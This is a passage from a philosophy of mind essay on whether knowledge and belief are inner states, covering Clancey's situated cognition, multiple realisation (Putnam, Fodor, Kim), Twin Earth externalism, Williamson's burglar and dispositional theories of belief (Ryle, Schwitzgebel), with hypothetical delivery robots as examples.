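Clancey's last example is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that draws people standing in a garden. Viewers see depth in the pictures, but the depth comes from simple rules about the flat page, such as finding enough space for the next figure. AARON has only a sparse, general description of objects and no internal picture of the drawing it is making. It never plans a line completely, but keeps comparing the drawing with the result it is working toward. Clancey concluded that observers attribute knowledge of depth to the program. AARON is also limited by what Cohen built into it. Clancey later remarked that it could produce endless different drawings, but always with many trees, fewer than a dozen people and no crocodiles. Cohen had rewritten it four times in a decade.

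### A program that does store its rules

These cases strengthen Clancey's warning. People who saw only the behaviour could credit each machine with knowledge of its surroundings, but they would often be wrong to expect a matching description inside it. The classical planner is a problem for his argument, however, because it stores and uses the kind of descriptions that observers ascribe to it.

MYCIN, an earlier medical expert system, also worked by applying stored rules. Suppose someone who had never seen the program read a thousand of its consultations and worked out a set of rules that predicted its questions. She would be an observer with her own purposes. Her rules would summarise many consultations and characterise MYCIN's dealings with doctors and their patients. All of Clancey's premises would therefore be true of her description. Yet her rules might match, line for line, the rules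 in memory that made the program ask those questions. Since the premises can be true even when there is such a match, they can't show that an observer's rules for a human expert don't match rules inside the expert.

Clancey thought that people misunderstood why expert systems worked, though he did not deny that the systems stored rules. Some of MYCIN's conclusions depended on whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened resistance to infection. Engineers could add that a pregnant woman counts as one, but the doctor at the keyboard still had to judge whether a woman who had missed a period was pregnant. The program only manipulated the words the doctor typed. This is a reason to give MYCIN's users some of the credit for its competence, but not to doubt that the stored rules caused the program to ask its questions.

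### The exchange with Vera and Simon

In January 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* published a debate about "situated action", a loose family of views that intelligent behaviour depends more on interaction with the surroundings than on inner plans and symbols. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, Newell's collaborator for decades, argued that symbols could explain everything their opponents had described. Replies came from Agre, James Greeno and Joyce Moore, Suchman (1993, *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*), and Clancey.

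Lucy Suchman argued in a 1987 book that plans do little to control action as it happens. Her example was a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but, once in the water, abandons the plan and relies on her skills. Vera and Simon answered that a good plan is rarely a fixed sequence of movements, and that it also includes ways of getting back on course. They granted that even expert canoeists must sometimes abandon their plans, but thought that anyone without the skill to keep roughly to the planned route would be foolish to set out.

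Vera and Simon defined a symbol broadly, as a pattern that denotes something and that a system can compare with other patterns, behaving differently if they match. By this definition, the activity of a single neuron could be a symbol, and the person need not be conscious of it. Brooks's robots use symbols because they convert sonar readings into patterns that determine movements. Pengi does too, since "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" denotes a bee. It denotes different bees at different times, just as the English word "she" denotes different women. They concluded that there was no evidence for cognition without at least minimal representation.

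They also described two programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. One program keeps a list of goals in memory. Before it can move the largest disk, it must move the smaller ones out of the way, which is a smaller version of the same puzzle. It can work through the whole list without checking the pegs. The other program keeps only its current goal. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the final peg. If something blocks that disk, it tries to move the largest disk in the way to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a move it can make. After making that move, it checks the pegs again.

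With three disks and no interference, both programs make the same seven moves. An observer could describe either program equally well as "clearing away the small disks to free the large one." But if someone moves a disk halfway through, the program with the list can't recover, while the other carries on from the new position. Vera and Simon used the example to show that a symbol system can respond directly to its surroundings. It also supports Clancey's warning, because the same description fits a program that stores its subgoals and one that doesn't. An experimenter can sometimes tell two mechanisms apart without looking inside the machine, by disturbing it and watching what happens. People vary in the same way, since beginners often go by what they see on the pegs and, with practice, tend to plan the movement of whole stacks.

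Clancey objected that the broad definition made "symbol system" a useless term, since it would cover vending machines, cats and people. He distinguished first-person from third-person representations. A first-person representation is one an agent makes, perceives and interprets, as a shopper does with a shopping list. A third-person representation is a structure that a scientist can match with something else. For example, a biologist can treat a DNA sequence as a code for an organism's features, but the organism doesn't read its own DNA. Clancey explained that when researchers on situated action deny that there are internal representations, they mean first-person ones.

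Much of the disagreement was about the word "symbol". Vera and Simon did not require a person to perceive the symbols in her brain, and Clancey did not deny that structures in the brain coordinate what she does. But they still disagreed about what those structures are like. Vera and Simon compared memory to an indexed encyclopedia, and Clancey thought this comparison wrongly attributed to the brain something people do with books.

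The philosopher Peter Slezak (1994) thought both sides had missed something. In *Situated Cognition*, he discusses a story that Greeno had used against symbolic theories. A dieter who had studied calculus needed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of multiplying the fractions, the dieter measured out half a cup, spread it in a circle and cut away a quarter. Greeno took this to show that people use the resources of a situation rather than symbolic computation. Slezak agreed with Vera and Simon that it does not show this. The dieter did no conscious arithmetic, but symbolic theories concern processes that people are mostly unaware of.

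Slezak thought, though, that Clancey had a serious point about the nature of symbols, which Vera and Simon had not answered. Newell had once introduced symbol systems with the examples of books and of the fish as a symbol of Christianity. These have meaning because people give it to them, but no one reads the patterns in a brain, so saying that those patterns "denote" things does not explain how they come to be about anything. Vera and Simon had told their critics to "get out of the armchair" and do empirical work. Slezak replied that experiments would not clear up a conceptual confusion, because the available evidence would look the same to both sides.

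### The modest claim and the strong one

Clancey's modest claim is that nobody should infer a mechanism from a knowledge-level description alone. The circuit robot, AARON and the two puzzle programs all support this claim. It applies equally to inferring that an agent has no stored rules, since MYCIN had them.

Clancey also made a more definite claim about people. When the education researcher Andrea diSessa took him to deny that there are any internal representations at all, he called this "an absurd misreading". He denied only that there are internal representations of knowledge, by which he meant expressions in a language, like the rules in an expert system. Human memory, he wrote, is better thought of as a capacity than as a repository. This could well be true, but it isn't established by his argument about observers or by his observation that children speak before anyone teaches them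 grammar. The observation shows that children don't need to learn the rules from a teacher first, but their brains might still use rules they are unaware of.

The strong claim is that people store no representations of any kind. Clancey can be read as making this claim, since he wrote in 1989 that representations exist physically only in things such as statements, drawings, programs and silent speech. If a representation must be something that a person perceives and interprets, the claim is true almost by definition, because people don't perceive the states of their own neurons. It could then be true even if those states carry information about the world. In Vera and Simon's broader sense of "representation", the claim is about how brains work and needs evidence from brains.

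Clancey looked for that evidence in the work of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. On Clancey's account, the brain forms a new organisation of neurons each time someone acts, one that earlier activity has made more likely, rather than retrieving a stored structure. Clancey presented this as a highly simplified set of hypotheses. Even if they are correct, the fact that the physical structure is new each time wouldn't show that nothing is stored, since a computer can copy a stored file to a different part of its memory every time it uses it. Clancey also thought it reasonable to suppose that the brain's language areas contain stable maps which a scientist could interpret as third-person symbols. He expected them to stand for relations between perceptions, values and actions rather than for separate concepts.

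## Multiple realisation and dependence on surroundings as obstacles to identity

Before Clancey wrote, philosophers had developed two arguments more direct than his against type identity, the view that a kind of belief is a kind of inner state. One starts from creatures that differ physically but seem to share a mental state, and the other from people who are physically alike but seem to believe different things.

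### Pain in mammals and octopuses

In the 1950s J. J. C. Smart and others proposed that sensations are brain processes, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, a paper first published in 1967, agreed that such a claim makes sense. Temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules, even though the two phrases don't mean the same. But he thought the claim about sensations was probably false, for these reasons:

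1. If pain is a brain state, then there is some physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, and their brains are very different.
3. It would therefore be surprising if they all shared such a state.
4. The theory is meant to cover every psychological state, so a single exception would refute it. Hunger, for example, very probably has a different physical basis in an octopus and in a mammal.

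Putnam concluded only that pain is unlikely to be identical to a physical state. He pointed out that octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have given them the same physical state for pain. But he thought this was an ambitious expectation, especially if it also had to hold for any life on other planets.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Such a state can be described with a table that gives, for each combination of inner state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table does not specify what the states are made of. People judge from an animal's behaviour that it is hungry, and Putnam argued that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry.

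Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned this into an argument about every science other than physics. Suppose a science has a law that situations of kind S<sub>1</sub> bring about situations of kind S<sub>2</sub>. On the standard view of the time, reducing the law to physics takes two "bridge laws", which match each of its kinds with a physical kind, and a physical law connecting those:

- Law of the higher science: S<sub>1</sub> → S<sub>2</sub>
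- Bridge laws: S<sub>1</sub> ↔ P<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> ↔ P<sub>2</sub>
- Law of physics: P<sub>1</sub> → P<sub>2</sub>

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but some people pay with strings of wampum, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description that fitted all payments would be a long list of unrelated alternatives and would have to cover forms of money that nobody has invented yet. If it named a single physical kind, Fodor wrote, that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He thought psychology was probably in the same position, because nervous systems may reach the same psychological end by different means and computers might satisfy psychological descriptions without neurons.

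This also explains why the laws of psychology have exceptions while, as Fodor assumed, the laws of physics do not. Suppose that, as a rule, a delivery robot turns right at the fork when it knows the short corridor is blocked. The rule might fail for the circuit robot if it gets so cold that a charged capacitor no longer changes the turn. An engineer can explain that failure from the circuit without any exception to the laws of electricity.

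### Kim's reply from jade

Fodor's argument assumes that a list of alternative states is not itself a kind. If pain is state N<sub>h</sub> in humans, N<sub>r</sub> in reptiles and N<sub>m</sub> in Martians, someone could say that pain is the state of being in N<sub>h</sub> or N<sub>r</sub> or N<sub>m</sub>. Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc. Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asked what was wrong with it, and his answer also raises problems for Putnam and Fodor.

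Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if its observed instances support its unobserved ones, and many regard this as a mark of a law. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose that millions of jade samples have been green, but all of them turn out to be jadeite. "Jade is green" would no longer seem well supported, because nobody had examined any nephrite. Kim concluded that "jade is green" is two laws joined together, and that evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

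A list is a problem only if the things on it are too different for evidence about one to carry over to another. Kim used this point to answer the objection that any kind can be split up in this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet "emeralds are green" is still a good law. He replied that the two sorts of emerald are alike in the ways that matter to their colour, so evidence about African emeralds is also evidence about the rest.

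Kim then applied this to the generalisation that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If it holds for humans, it is because of how human brains work. Martians, by hypothesis, have quite different brains, so the human evidence gives little reason to expect it to hold for them. The more varied the physical bases of pain are, the less pain looks like something a science could have laws about. Kim argued that multiple realisation therefore breaks psychology up, although it was supposed to protect psychology as an independent science with its own kinds.

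He supported this with two principles. One is that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers. The other is that a particular instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. It follows that pains with different physical bases have different causal powers and belong to different scientific kinds. (His exclusion argument goes further and questions whether a mental state does any causal work beyond that of its realiser.)

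Kim proposed many local reductions of psychology instead of a single general one. A bridge law can be restricted to a species, so that a human is in pain if and only if she is in neural state N<sub>h</sub>. Neurologists can then use this law to explain the laws of human pain. If people differed greatly, the law would have to be restricted further, to a single person if necessary. "Pain" without any restriction would be either a name for the list of alternatives or, like "jade", a useful word that picks out no single property in nature. Kim still accepted that there are pains, just as there are pieces of jade.

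The older view still has defenders. Barry Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes his title from a question that Fodor asked in reply to Kim. Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, grants that Kim found a real flaw but holds that much of the anti-reductionist view survives. He also recalls an example of Putnam's that helps show where the jade comparison might break down. A rigid round peg one inch across won't fit through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch, whatever the peg and the board are made of. Someone who had tested only metal pegs could confidently predict the same result for a wooden one, because the explanation depends only on rigidity and shape. Metal and wood differ at least as much as jadeite and nephrite, so physical variety alone doesn't make a generalisation unprojectible. Projectibility depends on whether the generalisation holds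 because of something the different cases share.

Some generalisations about the delivery robots are like the one about pegs. Any robot whose record of the crates controls its turn at the fork will go right, whether the record is a mark or a charge. Other generalisations are like the one about jade. A thousand trials with map robots would be poor evidence about how a circuit robot copes with crates in the return passage, because its charge does not affect what it does there. Kim's argument is therefore strong against psychological laws that depend on the details of a particular brain, and weaker against laws that follow from an organisation that several kinds of brain might share.

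### Whether real cases are common

Both sides of that dispute assumed that nature contains plenty of multiple realisation. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), argue that the evidence for it is much weaker than philosophers suppose. They begin by asking what would count. Two things realise the same kind in different ways, on their account, only if they meet four conditions:

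1. One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that make them members of the same kind in the first.
4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of that kind.

Two corkscrews with different coloured handles fail the third condition, since colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two with slightly different handle lengths fail the fourth. A waiter's corkscrew, which has one hinged lever, and a two-lever corkscrew pass as a pair because they pull the cork in different ways.

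Many of the standard examples of multiple realisation fail. In one experiment, researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. As Janet Levin (2016) explains in her review of the book, the rewired ferrets were worse than normal ones at telling things apart, and they saw well to the extent that cells in their auditory cortex had rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex. The experiment therefore doesn't show the same function arising from a different physical structure.

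Memory is a harder case. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, memory is realised in humans by the hippocampus and in bees by structures called mushroom bodies. Polger and Shapiro reply to such cases that "memory" covers several different psychological capacities, and that the physical differences between species go with differences in what the animals can do. Kim similarly divides pain by species, but Polger and Shapiro want independent psychological evidence for each division.

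Kenneth Aizawa, commenting on Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, objected that the ferrets were a poor choice because they had not evolved to cope with having their nerves rerouted. He suggested looking for the same function with changing parts in growth, which animals did have to evolve to cope with. For example, the reflex that moves the eyes to keep images steady when the head turns has to go on working as a child's head gets bigger. Polger and Shapiro doubted that anyone had ever thought such adjustments blocked reduction, as multiple realisation was supposed to do. Levin has the opposite worry, that Polger and Shapiro make "same physical kind" too loose. They seem to allow that a silicon machine could count as relevantly like a brain, but that case might just as well be one of multiple realisation.

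Some philosophers think that none of this evidence matters, because it is enough that a creature with a very different brain *could* share our mental states. Richard Fumerton wrote that watching enough *Star Trek* would establish the point. Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, reply that a scarcity of actual cases should make it harder to show that such cases are possible. This seems right about pain or memory, because the two sides disagree about what those states are. It is less persuasive about computer programs, since engineers run the same program on different hardware every day. But that settles the question for beliefs only if having a belief is like running a program, which someone who identifies beliefs with brain states will deny.

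### What remains of identity

Even if multiple realisation is everywhere, it rules out only the matching of kinds with kinds. Fodor himself accepted token identity. He replaced the bridge laws with statements that allow alternatives:

S ↔ P<sub>1</sub> or P<sub>2</sub> or … or P<sub>n</sub>

Read as a claim about events, this says that every case of S is identical with a case of one of the physical states on the list, just as each payment is identical with some movement of wampum, paper or ink. Fodor added that scientists could have good evidence for this without ever finding a type of brain state to go with a type of mental state. They would need to show that the different brain states share whatever properties make them cases of the same mental state, such as their effects on behaviour. (Donald Davidson defended token identity on other grounds, from a view about causes and strict laws.)

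Even with multiple realisation, knowledge can also still be physically realised, and particular events can still be explained physically. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every law of a higher science from the claim that it can explain every particular event that science explains. An engineer can explain each right turn of each robot even if no short physical description fits them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical form, in which one system realises the same mental state in different ways at different times. The map robot would be an example if it moved its list from memory to disk. Its knowledge would still be something physical both before and after the move.

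### Twin Earth and arthritis

The argument from surroundings holds the inner state fixed and varies the belief. In the best-known example, from the 1970s, Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H<sub>2</sub>O but a compound with a long formula, which he shortened to XYZ. People there drink it and call it "water". Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone could have told the two liquids apart, and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. Each looks at a lake and thinks, "That's water."

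1. Oscar's word "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O, and his twin's refers to XYZ.
2. So what Oscar believes is true only if the lake contains H<sub>2</sub>O, and what his twin believes is true only if it contains XYZ.
3. Beliefs that are true under different conditions are different beliefs.
4. Oscar and his twin are alike inside.
5. So people who are alike inside can differ in what they believe.

Putnam's conclusion was about what words mean, and other philosophers, including Tyler Burge, extended it to beliefs. Human bodies are full of water, so the twins can't be exact duplicates, but the example works as well with a metal that neither of them contains. The first premise is the most open to doubt. If a traveller brought Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would call it water. Putnam thought Oscar would be mistaken, because Oscar uses the word for the same stuff as the liquid around him, whatever that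 turns out to be. Someone who thinks that in 1750 "water" meant any clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes will say that Oscar is right and that the twins share a belief.

Burge gives an example that doesn't depend on another planet or hidden chemistry. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He then comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong.

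1. Before seeing the doctor, the man believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, and this was false.
2. Now imagine that he had lived exactly the same life as far as his body and brain are concerned, but in a community where doctors and everyone else used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community nobody has picked out arthritis as we understand it, so he has no beliefs about arthritis. He believes that he has the other, wider ailment in his thigh, and this is true.
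4. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases.
5. So what he believes depends partly on how other people use a word.

Burge thought the man had a false belief about his thigh, though a critic can say that he believed something true and only used the wrong word for it. When the doctor corrects him, the man concludes that he was wrong about his illness, rather than explaining that he meant something else by "arthritis". And if people had to understand a word fully to have the corresponding belief, most would have far fewer beliefs than they suppose, since few could define "inflation" or "virus" correctly.

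If either argument works, believing that one has arthritis is not a kind of inner state, however inner states are classified. This conclusion is stronger than the one from multiple realisation, because restricting the identity to one species or one person, as Kim does, doesn't help if the same brain could have had a different belief. The belief may still be in the head, just as a sunburn is in the skin even though it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

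### Fodor's narrow content and Burge's answer

Fodor, who wanted beliefs to be causes of behaviour, replied that psychologists should classify them differently. Kim notes that Fodor relied on the principle that sciences sort things by their causal powers, which Kim also used against him. A liquid on a distant planet can affect what Oscar does only by affecting his brain, and his brain is just like his twin's. Fodor concluded that their states have the same causal powers and so belong to the same psychological kind.

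Fodor argued that the powers of Oscar and his twin must be compared in the same surroundings. Oscar's thirst leads him to drink H<sub>2</sub>O and his twin's leads him to drink XYZ, but if Oscar woke up on Twin Earth, he would drink XYZ too. Fodor also pointed out that it is easy to invent relations that make no difference to what a thing can do. For example, one could call every particle in the universe an "H-particle" while a certain coin lies heads up and a "T-particle" while it lies tails up. Turning the coin over would change every particle from one sort to the other, but this change should not matter to physics.

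He called what the twins share narrow content. Ordinary, or broad, content is what makes a belief true or false, and it depends on the surroundings. Narrow content is a rule, or function, that gives a broad content for each set of surroundings:

- Oscar's state, on Earth → the belief that the lake contains H<sub>2</sub>O
- the same state, on Twin Earth → the belief that the lake contains XYZ

A copy of the map robot in an identical building across town has the same mark in its memory, but that mark is about a different corridor. The two marks share a narrow content, roughly "the corridor at this place on the list is blocked", and an engineer could explain each robot's turns without knowing which building it was in. Oscar's narrow content, however, is difficult to put into words because an English speaker's "water" already refers to H<sub>2</sub>O.

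Burge answered that sciences do classify things by their relations to other things, and that the causal powers that matter depend on what a science is trying to explain. A biologist calls an organ a heart partly because of what it does for the body it is in. Burge's main example was the study of vision. A psychologist may say that a visual state represents a thin shadow because shadows normally cause it, even though a narrow crack sometimes does too. In a world where only cracks ever caused that state, it would represent cracks, even if the perceiver were physically identical to one here. On Burge's view, such explanations already use broad content successfully.

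The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker made a similar point against Fodor, who accepted that some relational properties define kinds in the special sciences. She argued that his case against broad content either fails or would exclude all relational properties too. The coin example shows that some relations are useless to science, but it doesn't show that being surrounded by H<sub>2</sub>O is one of them.

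The kind of content psychology needs seems to depend on what it has to explain. The state Oscar shares with his twin is enough to explain why his hand moved toward the glass, but an explanation of why people on Earth are so good at finding H<sub>2</sub>O has to mention H<sub>2</sub>O. Fodor later decided that psychology could do without narrow content, and he tied content to the information that inner states carry about the world. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) discusses the difficulty this creates for him. If content depends on such links to the world, computational facts about an agent do not seem enough to give its states their content.

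### A burglar who knew

Knowledge in the philosopher's sense depends more obviously on the surroundings, because people can know only what is true. A common response is to divide knowing into a mental part, the belief, and a non-mental part, which includes the belief's truth. On this view, only the belief matters for explaining what someone does. Timothy Williamson rejected this division, arguing that knowing is itself a mental state and that it sometimes explains an action better than believing does.

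Williamson's example is a burglar who searches a house all night, although staying longer makes him more likely to be caught. Williamson explains that the burglar kept going because he *knew* there was a diamond in the house. Suppose instead that he had only believed it, because someone had told him there was a diamond under the bed, when it was actually in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would have been true, but based on a falsehood. He would have looked under the bed, found nothing, and probably gone home.

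If he knew, his belief did not rest on a false premise of that kind, so the search was less likely to turn up something that would make him abandon it. Williamson's claim is about probability:

P(he searches all night | he knew) > P(he searches all night | he truly believed)

The claim allows for exceptions. A burglar who knows about a diamond may still give up if he finds misleading evidence, such as a forged receipt suggesting that the owner has sold it.

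A natural objection is that the comparison is unfair to belief. The man who went home believed the diamond was under the bed, and the man who stayed presumably believed it might be anywhere in the house. These further beliefs explain the difference without any mention of knowledge. The diamond's presence also seems unnecessary to the explanation. If the owner had taken it away five minutes before the burglar arrived, the burglar would not have known it was there, but he would have opened the same drawers and stayed until morning.

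Williamson can reply that the further beliefs vary between burglars. One may have seen the diamond through a window and another may have read an insurance form, and different discoveries would make each give up. "He knew it was there" applies to all of them, much as "rigid" applies to both metal and wooden pegs. Replacing knowledge with very firm belief would not help, because that would include people who are simply stubborn, and stubbornness is a different explanation of why someone stays.

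Williamson's burglar argument defends knowledge as a useful general explanation when we don't know the details of the burglar's beliefs. It is less convincing once we have those details, because they also predict what he will do when he finds nothing under the bed. Whichever explanation is better, knowing in this sense can't be the same as any state inside the burglar, and Williamson does not claim that it is. At Newell's knowledge level, which allows knowledge to be false, an observer would ascribe the same knowledge to the burglar in the house with the diamond and to his duplicate in the house without one, and would expect both to search all night.

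## Beliefs as dispositions, and systems that behave alike but work differently

An observer who says that both burglars believe there is a diamond in the house expects both to search all night. According to dispositional accounts of belief, she has said nearly everything there is to say about their belief, because having it consists in being disposed to act in such ways. A person can have that disposition whatever is going on inside him.

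### What a person would do

Gilbert Ryle, from whom Clancey took the idea of a category mistake, gave the classic account of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that people who explain an action by a belief are reporting a hidden event that caused it. Suppose Maria, at a dinner party, believes that the last bus leaves at ten. She keeps looking at the clock, turns down coffee and tells another guest to hurry. If it were two minutes to ten, she would be running. On Ryle's account, a friend who says what Maria believes is saying how to expect her to act, including in circumstances that never arise, rather than guessing at a hidden cause of her conduct.

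In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block cites Ryle's view that having a disposition is not a matter of being in a special state or going through a change. For Ryle, a brittle glass is one that breaks easily, and its brittleness is not a further thing inside the glass that makes it break.

Ryle expected people to call his theory behaviourist, and they did. In philosophy, behaviourism is the view that statements about the mind are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, argues that the label does not fit Ryle, because people are also disposed to think and feel things. So some of the objections that made behaviourism unpopular may not apply to his theory.

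Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised the most influential of these objections, which is that how someone acts on a desire also depends on their other desires and beliefs. Block illustrates it with a man who wants an ice cream cone. A behaviourist might say that the man is disposed to grasp a cone if someone offers him one, but he won't grasp it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if he would rather not owe anyone a favour.

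The same problem arises for Maria's belief about the bus. A definition might begin like this:

Saying that Maria believes the last bus leaves at ten means that she will leave before ten if she wants to catch it and believes the clock is right.

The right-hand side mentions a desire and another belief, so the behaviourist has to define those too. But wanting to catch the last bus will make her leave before ten only if she believes that it leaves at ten, so the definition is circular.

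Even descriptions of behaviour can presuppose mental states. Block points out that the same movements might be a throw if they had one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if they had another. Saying that Maria "turned down" coffee likewise implies something about what she meant by shaking her head.

Chisholm and Geach's objection defeats attempts to define beliefs one at a time in terms of behaviour. It is less damaging to the claim that a person's beliefs and desires, taken together, consist in her dispositions. Owens defends a similar view, on which talk of beliefs and desires describes someone's overall "dispositional profile". Newell's observer also ascribes knowledge and goals together, and different combinations can fit the same behaviour, as in the example of Garfield's raid on the refrigerator. Anyone who thinks this profile is all there is to having beliefs and desires must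 say that two combinations don't differ if they would lead to the same thoughts, feelings and actions in every possible circumstance.

### Stereotypes and a closed bridge

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has revived the dispositional account in a looser form. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he holds that a person believes something when she has the relevant pattern of behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, and cognitive dispositions are tendencies to draw certain conclusions and make other changes in one's thinking. Each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, and a person has the belief when she fits the stereotype well enough.

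Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject the account in *Against dispositionalism*, where they illustrate it with the belief that there is bourbon in the cabinet. Someone with this belief will go to the cabinet if she wants to make a Manhattan, may feel disappointed if she finds only rye there, and will presumably conclude that there is alcohol in the house. Since the stereotype includes feelings and thoughts, Schwitzgebel is not trying to define the mind in non-mental terms, so Chisholm and Geach's circularity objection doesn't apply to his account.

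A person can partly fit a stereotype, and Schwitzgebel regards this as an advantage of his view. In one of his examples, someone receives an email saying that a bridge will be closed, but sets out for the bridge anyway and remembers the email only when she is nearly there. Suppose she read the email on Monday and is driving to work on Tuesday. If a colleague had asked her that morning whether the bridge was open, she would have said no. But she takes her usual route, feels no unease, and promises her passenger that they will arrive by nine. When she sees the barrier, she groans at her stupidity, whereas someone who had never heard about the closure would be astonished.

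Did she believe, as she left home, that the bridge was closed? Schwitzgebel thinks that she partly did and partly didn't, and that no hidden fact settles the matter. In a passage that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote, he writes: "Display the dispositional structure and you're done". He treats other cases in the same way, such as a mother who says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but tells her therapist that she is worried about it. By contrast, he argues, anyone who thinks that believing is having a stored representation must hold that the driver either had "the bridge is closed" in store or did not. (This is one of several objections he makes to stored representations.)

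Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that there is a yes-or-no fact about what the driver has stored, but deny that this makes her case hard to explain. On their view, people keep beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, which may contradict each other and which different mental processes use at different times. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street and the railroad were parallel, although he also believed that one ran north to south and the other east to west. On this view, he could keep all these beliefs because he never brought them together. Similarly, the driver stored a belief about the bridge, but the processes that chose her route did not access it.

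Access to a belief can vary in degree even if storage doesn't. It can vary in how many processes can use the belief, how quickly they can do so, and how many kinds of reminder work. Schwitzgebel describes a man who gradually forgets an acquaintance's name over a lifetime, and asks when he stops believing that this is her name. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the description omits details needed to answer. If the man can pick the name out of a list but can't produce it unaided, it is still stored, but he may have lost it if no reminder helps.

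A robot could have the driver's problem. Suppose the map robot keeps a second copy of its list for answering visitors' questions, and a fault stops it from updating the copy its planner uses. It tells visitors at the reception desk that the short corridor is blocked, then drives into the crates. An engineer who finds the two lists learns something she could not have learned from a catalogue of the robot's dispositions, such as which part to repair.

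This reply shows that in-between cases are compatible with stored representations, but Schwitzgebel can still say that the driver only partly believed that the bridge was closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", since stored representations can affect people in ways that everyday talk of belief doesn't track. They conclude that psychologists should decide what people believe. Schwitzgebel's account may better suit someone who wants to know what the driver's passenger means by "she believes the bridge is closed", even if the driver's brain contains a record of the email. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that neither of Schwitzgebel's changes, the wider range of dispositions and the appeal to stereotypes, rescues the dispositional account.

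### Whether a disposition causes anything

Maria left the party because she believed that the last bus went at ten. If her belief was a disposition, it is natural to ask whether that disposition made her leave. Philosophers call what happens when a disposition shows itself its manifestation, as breaking is the manifestation of fragility. Ryle denied that a disposition causes its manifestation, but the Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that it does, because he identified the disposition with its physical basis. A rubber band, for example, is elastic because it contains long, tangled molecules. One can argue for the identity like this:

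1. The band's elasticity makes it spring back when someone lets go.
2. Its having those molecules makes it spring back when someone lets go.
3. If two properties contribute exactly the same thing to what happens, they are one property.
4. So the band's elasticity is its having those molecules.

*Three theses about dispositions* (1982), by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, rejects this conclusion. It holds that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and causes nothing. Multiple realisation supports the second claim. A steel spring is elastic without containing any of the rubber band's molecules, so being elastic can't be the same as having them. And if the molecules are enough to make the band spring back, its elasticity seems to add nothing to the cause. On this view, the first step of the argument for identity is false.

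Armstrong's side can answer that this band's elasticity is one physical property and that spring's elasticity is another, much as Kim divided pain by species. The cost is that "elastic" no longer names a single property that all elastic things share. The other side keeps the shared property but has to accept that it causes nothing, at least if causing requires doing some of the work. (One might instead count a property as a cause because it made the difference to what happened.)

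The choice matters for beliefs. If Armstrong is right, the circuit robot's disposition to turn right at the fork is the charge in its capacitor together with the wiring, so identifying the robot's knowledge with that disposition means identifying it with an inner state. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right, the circuit robot can share the disposition with the map robot, but its wheels turn because of the charge rather than the disposition.

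Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this choice to argue against the dispositional account. If dispositions don't cause anything, their bases must be the causes. If the bases are brain states, they are probably too varied for anyone to make reliable predictions about them as a group. If they are psychological states, the obvious candidates are mental representations, which would then have the causal role that beliefs were supposed to have. They also argue that Schwitzgebel can't simply deny that beliefs are causes, because he accepts that people reason from their beliefs, and reasoning is a causal process in which some beliefs produce others.

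The second half of this argument skips a step. The basis of a disposition could be organised in a way that explains behaviour without containing a representation for each belief. For example, an engineer can explain the circuit robot's right turn by the charge and the wiring without deciding whether the charge represents the corridor. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer experimental evidence for the further claim that human reasoning needs representations.

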